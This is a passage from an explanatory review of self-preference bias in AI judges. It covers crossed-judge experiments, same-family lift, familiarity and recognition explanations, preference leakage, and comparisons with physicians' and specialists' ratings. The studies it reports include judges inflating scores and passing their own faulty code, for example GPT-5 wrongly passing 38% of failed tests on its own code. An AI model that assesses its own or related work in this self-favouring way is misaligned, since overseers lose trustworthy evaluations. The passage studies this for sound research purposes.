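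Each of the four judges compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, averaged over the two orders. Let P(j,c) be the average support that judge j gives to candidate family c. It has four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j,c).

Here μ is the overall mean, a(j) is the judge effect, b(c) is the candidate's quality as judged on average, and γ(j,c) is the interaction, the extra support judge j gives candidate c. By convention, the candidate effects sum to zero, and so do the interactions for each judge and for each candidate. Each comparison is worth exactly one point, so every judge's average support is 0.5, which makes μ = 0.5 and a(j) = 0.

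The obvious way to measure the bias of family f's judge is to compare its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Arrange P in a table with a row for each judge, and this comparison runs along one row. Because the candidate effects sum to zero, the other three average −b(f)/3, and their interactions with this judge average −γ(f,f)/3. The difference is therefore

b(f) + γ(f,f) + [b(f) + γ(f,f)]/3 = (4/3) × [b(f) + γ(f,f)].

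The family's quality, b(f), is still there. A strong family makes its judge look partial, and a weak family hides its judge's partiality.

Comparing down a column avoids the problem. The researcher takes one candidate family and compares the support from its own judge with the average support from the other three judges. Each of these numbers contains the same 0.5 + b(f), which cancels, and the other judges' interactions average −γ(f,f)/3. What remains is

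γ(f,f) + γ(f,f)/3 = (4/3) × γ(f,f).

Awuni and colleagues call this column difference the same-family lift. The row differences for Llama and Gemma below follow from the paper's support figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Row difference | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
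| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen's row difference is 0.160 and its lift is 0.076, while Yi's row difference is −0.004 and its lift is also 0.076. Judged by row differences, Qwen's judge looks highly partial and Yi's looks impartial, but mainly because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The row differences have a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley-Terry strengths, compared with −0.24 for the lifts.

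The average lift is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). It was almost the same when smaller judges ran at higher numerical precision, but fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. A lift also includes the effect of lower support from the other judges. Of Qwen's 7.6 points, 5.7 come from extra support from the Qwen judge, and 1.9 come from the other three giving Qwen less support than its average quality predicts.

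Other researchers use the same logic. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures "Answer Rank Bias" by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses a regression to adjust for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, and finds that judges are modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

### What the human labels and likelihoods add

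Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human labels. Two language-processing researchers, who did not know which models had written the responses, agreed on the verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. Adding their verdicts to a regression on 248 of these pairs raised the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382, so perceived quality did not explain the effect.

The crossed design nearly guarantees this outcome. Every judge saw every pair, so good responses were no more likely than bad ones to be scored by a judge from their own family, and controlling for quality could change little. It is harder to tell which judge is right. A Qwen judge might support Qwen more because it recognizes merits that the others miss. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with the human win rate would help, but the researchers did not use their human labels to validate the lifts.

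They also recorded how predictable each response was to each judge, using the probability that the judge assigned to its words. Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) that they gave other text. Adding this measure to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still significant. This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make a response both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

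### Judges that barely tell responses apart

The four-part model has no term for how well a judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones, so Yi's lift may reflect family preference or just the Yi judge's failure to detect its family's weaker responses. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497, while the other judges gave it 0.421, a lift of 0.076. A judge choosing at random would give Yi 0.5, a lift of 0.079. Random choice can't explain the lifts for Qwen and Llama, because the other judges already gave both families more than 0.5, but it could account for about half of Gemma's.

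*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it. The models wrote no text, so the judges couldn't respond to writing style.

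Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 on average and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjustment for the judges' severity and the quality of the selections, judges gave their own selections an average of 0.18 points extra. This effect disappeared (0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06) when Chae and colleagues dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score doesn't mark down weak work, including its own, and this can show up as favouritism in the statistical model.

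The average effect was zero, but it varied considerably between judges, so some may favour their own selections while others penalize them. The result also may not apply to dialogue, because choosing story elements is very different from answering a user, where style is part of what a judge reads.

### Order reversals and the choice of judges

The judges in the crossed experiment were also very sensitive to the order of the responses. They named different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs overall, with rates of 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Random inconsistency alone can't explain the highest rates. If a judge independently picks the response it prefers with probability p in each order, it names different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability q names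 different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)². Under this second model, Gemma's rate gives a q of about 0.88.

Awuni and colleagues scored a pair as half a win for each side when the verdict reversed after the order was swapped, which removes both position bias and any family preference from those pairs. On pairs with stable verdicts, the average same-family effect was 0.211, about three times the main estimate. That figure is probably too high, because many of the stable verdicts came from the Qwen judge and Qwen was also the strongest family, so the figure partly reflects a real difference in quality.

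The choice of judges also affected individual results. Replacing a panel of all four families with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma changed 58.3%, largely because of Gemma's position bias. Family preference explains only part of these changes, since any two judges disagree on some pairs. To measure the effect of family preference, a researcher could replace the related judge with an equally consistent one from a family that is not being tested and count how many outcomes change.

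## What makes a judge favour its own text

Crossed experiments show that judges favour responses from their own model family, but not why, and benchmark designers need to know the reason to choose a remedy. If a judge favours text because it recognizes its own writing, disguising that writing might help. If it favours any text that resembles its own, related models benefit too, and removing the judge's own model from the ranking won't be enough.

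### Recognizing its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by a person or another model, and answered separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning (extra training) on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time.

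Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a fine-tuned model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. As a control, they trained other versions to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read. These versions followed the same trend, so the cause remains unclear. For example, a model might use length both to guess which summary is its own and to decide which is better, without the guess affecting the decision. The team describes its results as evidence for a causal link but not proof, and it had no human ratings to control for quality.

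They also told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the two names. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

### Text that is easy to predict

A judge might favour its own text without recognizing the text as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity for that model.

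They first measured self-preference in eight judges, using human votes on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. Their score is

P(judge picks its own response, when voters did) − P(judge picks the other response, when voters did).

Voters preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 (0.945). They preferred the other response in 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (0.425). The difference between the two agreement rates, 0.520, was the largest among the eight judges.

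An unbiased judge could score as high as 0.520 if its own responses were usually better. Suppose GPT-4's response is really better in 95% of pairs, voters pick the better response 90% of the time, and an unbiased judge picks it 95% of the time. Most votes against GPT-4 are then mistakes, and a good judge shouldn't repeat them. The judge would agree with 94% of the votes for GPT-4 and 34% of the votes against it, for a score of 0.61. Voters in this example prefer GPT-4 86% of the time, close to the 88% in the real data. The real score of 0.520 is therefore weak evidence of bias.

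Wataoka and colleagues tested whether judges favour familiar text, using low perplexity as the measure of familiarity. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each response. Four of the six open models they could test favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For most of the models, responses with a similar perplexity advantage won about equally often whether or not the judge had written them. The team got similar results with newer Llama models, but couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the highest bias score.

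Familiarity seems to explain only part of the bias. In the crossed experiment by Awuni and colleagues, adjusting for likelihood, as a measure of familiarity, removed 61% of the same-family effect and left a significant remainder.

### Shared mistakes and shared training data

Models can also resemble one another in their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance with CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA corrects for chance, but its expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is about 81%. If they actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is about 0.46, which means they tend to give the same wrong answers.

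Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted correlated with the model's similarity to that judge, at 0.84 on average. Models more similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

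A judge can favour its own text without preferring its style, because a judge with no answer key tends to accept mistakes that it would also make. The same problem arises in dialogue benchmarks when a chatbot states facts, though exam questions can't show how much it matters for tone or helpfulness.

Similarity can also come from training. Developers often train a model on responses written by a stronger one, and the stronger model may later serve as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller student models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

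The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student, so the student's quality largely cancels out. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the leakage score for the pair is 20%.

| Judges and data sources | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
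|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over two benchmarks. Both pairings with large scores include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that each also favours the other's student, or Gemini may have unusual preferences that its student learned to match. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that shared training data does not always produce a measurable bias. Leakage grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and it was largest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features such as format. Outsiders will struggle to check for leakage in commercial models, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

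### Ranking the same clinical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study from a Stanford team, tested self-preference on clinical questions and conversations. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice, taken from an earlier physician study. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, shown in random order and without names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from first to eighth without ties.

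The main measure is

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Here is an example with four models, each ranking all four answers.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
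| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | +0.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | +1.33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | +1.33 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 | +1.00 |

Judge D ranks its own answer only third out of four, but every other judge ranks it last. Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for its quality, as in the column comparison that Awuni and colleagues used.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions over the 620 questions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

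| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
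| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

### Why the three measures disagree

Own-answer win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The rate reflects answer quality as well as bias. Claude Opus 5's rate of 99.4% is partly due to quality, since the other judges also ranked its answers best.

Score bias is the score a judge gives its own answer minus the average score the other judges give that answer. It reflects both self-preference and how harshly the judge scores in general. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. It probably scored all answers harshly, and its rivals' answers more harshly than its own.

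Answer Rank Bias avoids both problems but has two of its own. One is that a strong model has little room to move up in rank. Opus's average rank, calculated from its win rate, was 1.04 when it judged itself and about 2.01 when other judges ranked it, which gives a bias score of +0.97. The highest score it could have received, by ranking itself first every time, was +1.01.

Weak models have the opposite problem, as the Yi family did in the crossed experiment. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7.0. If it ranked answers at random, it would place its own at 4.5 on average and score about +2.5. The small positive scores of the two Qwen judges could therefore come from occasional failures to notice a bad answer. Such failures can't explain the two GPT results, because random ranking would have given Sol about +0.2 and Terra about −0.8.

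### Names, criteria and related models

The team repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with each answer labelled with its model's name. Average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so most of it doesn't depend on seeing a name. On another 100 questions, the judges ranked the answers without any criteria. The bias was 1.26 positions, which suggests that the criteria didn't cause it by rewarding a particular style.

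The family results offer a better clue to the cause. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. The team says it can't separate family preference from self-preference because this average includes each model's judgment of its own answer. But the two published averages allow a rough estimate of each. If judges favoured only their own answers, including their sibling's answers would cut the bias roughly in half, to about 0.6. Let t be the advantage a judge gives its own answer and s the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. The family figure is (t + s) / 2 = 1.27. For the main figure, one of the seven other judges is the sibling, so t − s/7 = 1.22. Together, these equations give an advantage of about 1.4 positions for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's.

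Judges therefore seem to favour answers from other models in their family almost as much as their own. Recognizing their own writing can't be the whole explanation, unless they also mistake the other models' writing for their own. Shared style, agreement on medical questions and overlapping training data would all be consistent with this pattern.

Length doesn't explain self-preference well. Longer answers ranked higher, but models showed less self-preference on their longer answers to single questions and more on their longer conversations.

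### Conversations with simulated patients

In the second half of the study, the eight models played a physician in 200 scenarios, and a Mistral model played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four per speaker. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns.

| Turns shown | Answer Rank Bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
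| 4 | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| 6 | +0.62 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| 8 | +0.61 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The differences between lengths were not significant (p = 0.17). The bias was about half as large as for single answers. This may be because a different model wrote the patient's turns, so less of each transcript carried the candidate's style, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to tell.

Conversation length affected win rates. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two turns and last after eight, and its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive throughout. The main change was that its conversations became worse than the others, so the drop in win rate is not evidence that the judge lost its bias.

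Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study was published, so each judge can only be compared with the other seven. As in the crossed experiment, a judge that correctly credits a merit the others miss will look biased.

### Labels without a writing style

Chae and colleagues had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list, and found almost the opposite. When the judges were not told which model had made each selection, average self-preference disappeared if two judges that barely distinguished between selections were excluded. Even with all ten judges included, the average self-preference of 0.18 points on a 7-point scale was not significant once the statistical model allowed the bias to vary between judges.

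A simple classifier could still identify the right model from its selections 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But nobody has shown that the judges could do the same, and they had no distinctive wording to use as a clue.

A second experiment added labels. For each judge, the team formed 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored about equally. The judge then rated every selection twice as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. (Each of these ratings was the average of three runs.)

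| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label moved scores by about 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. The second result is weak evidence about self-preference, because the study used pairs that the judge had already scored equally. Matching texts on a judge's own scores removes most of its bias along with any difference in quality.

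Six of the ten judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. When the team repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

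### What could reconcile the two studies

| | Clinical answers | Story selections |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Text written by each model | Lists of ready-made sentences |
| How it judges | Ranks eight answers side by side | Scores one selection at a time |
| Average bias with authors hidden | +1.22 positions | +0.18 points, or 0.003 without two judges |
| Effect of showing authorship | −0.09 positions | +0.43 points |

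The most obvious difference is that models wrote the clinical answers but not the sentences in the lists. If judges favour their own phrasing, layout or way of explaining things, the bias should appear only in the clinical answers. This explanation also fits the strong preference for sibling models. Chae and colleagues argue that their result is evidence against familiarity as the cause, because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But a judge can choose a sentence without finding its words easy to predict, so their experiment is not a strong test of the perplexity explanation.

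Ranking may also make the bias look larger. Averaging score bias over the eight clinical judges cancels out their severity and leaves +0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Relative to the scale, this is not much bigger than the 0.18 that Chae and colleagues found with all ten judges. But five of the eight clinical models had average scores between 4.08 and 4.33, so an extra 0.17 points would lift the lowest of these five past three of the others. When candidates are close, a small bonus can therefore move an answer several places in the ranking, which is what benchmarks usually report.

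The labels may have had opposite effects because they were worded differently. The clinical study used real model names, which carry reputations, and a model may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as itself. "Your own selection" clearly identifies the judge as the author without naming the model. A direct test would put true and false "your own answer" labels on the clinical answers. Until someone runs it, hiding authorship is an easy precaution, though the clinical results show that it won't remove most of the bias.

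*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, starts from a human standard, which both studies lack. It measures how far a judge's preference for a related model exceeds what human labels support, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 percentage points, and GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3. But if all the judges rated the same comparisons, the human labels appear in both excesses and cancel out, leaving another comparison between judges. Such a comparison supports the finding that judges favour related models' text, but it can't show that they are wrong to do so.

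### Whether yes-or-no criteria remove the effect

If self-preference comes from vague impressions of quality, precise criteria might prevent it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges on criteria that a program can check. They used the benchmarks IFEval, which has instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems where the judge has to say whether the code passes each test.

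They looked only at criteria that a response had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own responses by its average error rate on responses from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table also includes HealthBench, where they had no program to check the criteria and used the majority vote of five judges instead.

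| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Objective criteria did not remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, only two did, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was not significant because it was based on just 32 failed instructions. The bias on IFEval was much stronger when judges compared two responses than when they checked criteria or gave a single score, which fits the larger bias in the clinical rankings.

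GPT-5's ratio is 20 because it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed. Strong models make subtler mistakes, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code. This controls for test difficulty but not for blind spots, since a model that wrote a bug because it misunderstood the problem may misunderstand it again when it checks the code. Goel and colleagues' shared-mistake explanation would then apply to a model judging its own work.

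Of the three, HealthBench is closest to ordinary dialogue. After adjustment for overall leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. The majority vote included judges from all five families, which probably hides some of the bias. Leaving GPT-oss-120B's family out of the vote raised the model's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, though the estimate for communication is very imprecise.

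The same data allow a comparison of the older explanations. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio across nine open-weight judges was 1.88 for code the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for code it didn't. Familiarity explained the bias less well, because the ratio was still 1.48 when the team compared only the code each judge found easiest to predict. These results seem to fit recognition better, though they could also arise without it if judges both claim and pass code because it looks correct. Checking whether judges also claim other models' convincing but faulty code would help distinguish these explanations.

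## LLM judges compared with specialists on the same answers

Comparing LLM judges with one another can show that one of them scores its own model unusually high, but not which judge is right. Specialists' ratings of the same answers give better evidence of that. They can show that a judge scores everything too high, ranks the systems in a different order, or reaches the specialists' verdict for different reasons. These errors have different effects. For example, raising every score by half a point doesn't change the ranking, but it can lift an unsafe chatbot over a pass mark.

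### Physicians and judges on the same clinical questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The Stanford study of self-preference later reused these questions. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered them, and 149 US physicians made 1,156 pairwise comparisons of the answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On five criteria, they chose the better answer or rated the two about equal.

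The table shows each system's win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost), as judged by physicians who saw the answers without citations.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +26.2 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
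| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −18.0 | −30.2 |

The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs on the same criteria. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ordered the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 clearly favoured its own answers, above all on accuracy and clinical utility. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each judge's ranking matched the physicians' using Kendall's tau, averaged over the five criteria.

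| Judge | Average tau | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Panel of judges | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

The last column is derived from the tau values. Tau is a coarse measure here because four systems make only six pairs per criterion, or 30 across the five criteria. Swapping two neighbouring systems on one criterion lowers that criterion's tau by a third.

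The negative values also qualify the finding that judges agreed on the best system. The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five criteria. A judge that did the same would match them on at least 15 of the 30 pairs, so its average tau could not be negative. GPT-5.5 and the panel had negative averages, so each must have ranked another system first on at least one criterion.

A tau of 1 is not a realistic target for a judge, because the physicians' own ranking is uncertain. Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart on accuracy. Two physicians who rated the same pair often disagreed, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues also report separate results for physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account, and the agreement between these groups gives a rough yardstick for the judges. Ranking the systems by win difference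 within each group puts 25 of the 30 pairs in the same order, for an average tau of 0.67. The Gemini judge matched the physicians' order on 22 pairs, not far below that, while the GPT-5.5 judge matched it on 12, fewer than the 15 expected from a random order.

The judges' win differences were also more extreme than the physicians', which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence. The set-up probably explains part of this. The judges were prompted to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable" answers, whereas the physicians called a tie on accuracy in 45% of comparisons between Claude and Gemini. The physicians' figures also average over many people with different views. If 60% of physicians prefer system A on every question and nobody calls a tie, A's win difference is +20, but a single judge that always sides with the majority would give A +100.

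### Whether the physicians' ranking is a fair standard

The physicians may also have been biased toward longer answers. They judged every system more favorably on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on completeness was +29 when its answer was longer and −41 when it was shorter, and on accuracy it was +2 and −23. The accuracy gap suggests bias more strongly than the completeness gap does, because extra length can easily make an answer more complete but doesn't make its statements more accurate.

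Answer length explains neither of the main results, though. OpenEvidence had a win difference of +17 on accuracy even when its answer was shorter. GPT-5.5's own answers were usually short, so a bias towards long answers can't explain why it favoured them.

A bigger worry is that OpenEvidence, the company whose product won, helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians the company contacted completed the evaluation, and about half of those had an OpenEvidence account. Account holders gave OpenEvidence a win difference of +34 on accuracy, compared with +23 from the others, so familiarity may have widened its lead but doesn't explain all of it.

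Feng and colleagues mention another team that found general-purpose models ahead of specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. That team had 12 reviewers from one institution score answers one at a time, on questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT. So how specialists rank the systems may depend on who asks the questions and how the raters compare the answers. This matters more for the finding that OpenEvidence won than for the finding that the judges made errors, because the judges saw the same questions and answers as the physicians.

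### An earlier finding that judges side with lay users

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4 choose between replies from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists judged the same pairs of replies in their own field, as did ten lay users per topic.

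| Raters compared | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| One specialist and another | 75% | 72% |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences, so the models' verdicts resemble those of lay people. Jha offered the same untested explanation for why three newer judges leaned towards crowdworkers' preferences on MultiPref.

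The gap between lay users and specialists is less certain than it looks. All eight figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each group had one combined vote on each of 25 prompts. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on one prompt per topic, and lay users and specialists differed by nine prompts out of 50. A simple significance test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.05, much higher than the reported value of less than 0.0001.

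GPT-4 also judged the answers without guidance on what specialists look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro had such guidance when it judged empathy, and it agreed with Kumar and colleagues' experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Judges that score too high

Feng's and Szymanski's judges compared pairs of answers, so they gave no scores that could be inflated. Inflation appears when judges score each answer separately. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) collected responses from nine language models and one human source to 1,000 messages about mental health problems. Three people with psychiatric training and four LLM judges then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

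Of the 28 combinations of judge and quality, 26 had inflated averages. Empathy was inflated the most, by 0.58 to 0.82 points depending on the judge. The table shows five of the seven qualities for GPT-4o, which gave the highest empathy scores.

| Quality | Specialists' average | GPT-4o's average | Inflation | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.96 | 4.78 | +0.82 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
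| Guidance | 3.66 | 4.43 | +0.77 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Informativeness | 3.95 | 4.41 | +0.46 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Relevance | 4.48 | 4.87 | +0.39 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 4.71 | 4.93 | +0.22 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The last two columns are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the systems. Both equal 1 when raters agree perfectly. The consistency version is unaffected by a constant gap between two raters, while the absolute version counts that gap as error. On empathy, GPT-4o has high consistency but low absolute agreement, so it ordered the systems much as the specialists did but gave them higher scores. The consistency estimate is uncertain because there are so few systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

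Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating these correlations, so the correlations don't measure agreement on single replies, but the paper's mean squared errors do. For GPT-4o on empathy, the error is 1.39, of which the constant inflation accounts for 0.82² ≈ 0.67. The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 points. Subtracting 0.82 from every empathy score would correct the average but leave most single scores far from the specialists' scores.

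Consistency on safety was low, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges can't yet assess safety reliably. But the specialists gave all nine models between 4.46 and 4.96 for safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When scores are this close, even small errors can change the models' order. To find out whether judges recognize unsafe replies, researchers would need a set with more of them.

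Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, found a similar pattern with a newer system. They compared the therapist's reply at ten moments in recorded therapy sessions with a reply from GPT-5.2. Eleven mental health professionals and OpenAI's o3-mini scored both replies from 1 to 7. The professionals did not know which reply came from the therapist.

| Source of the reply | Professionals' average | Judge's average | Inflation |
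|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 3.52 | 4.47 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.30 | 6.65 | +1.35 |

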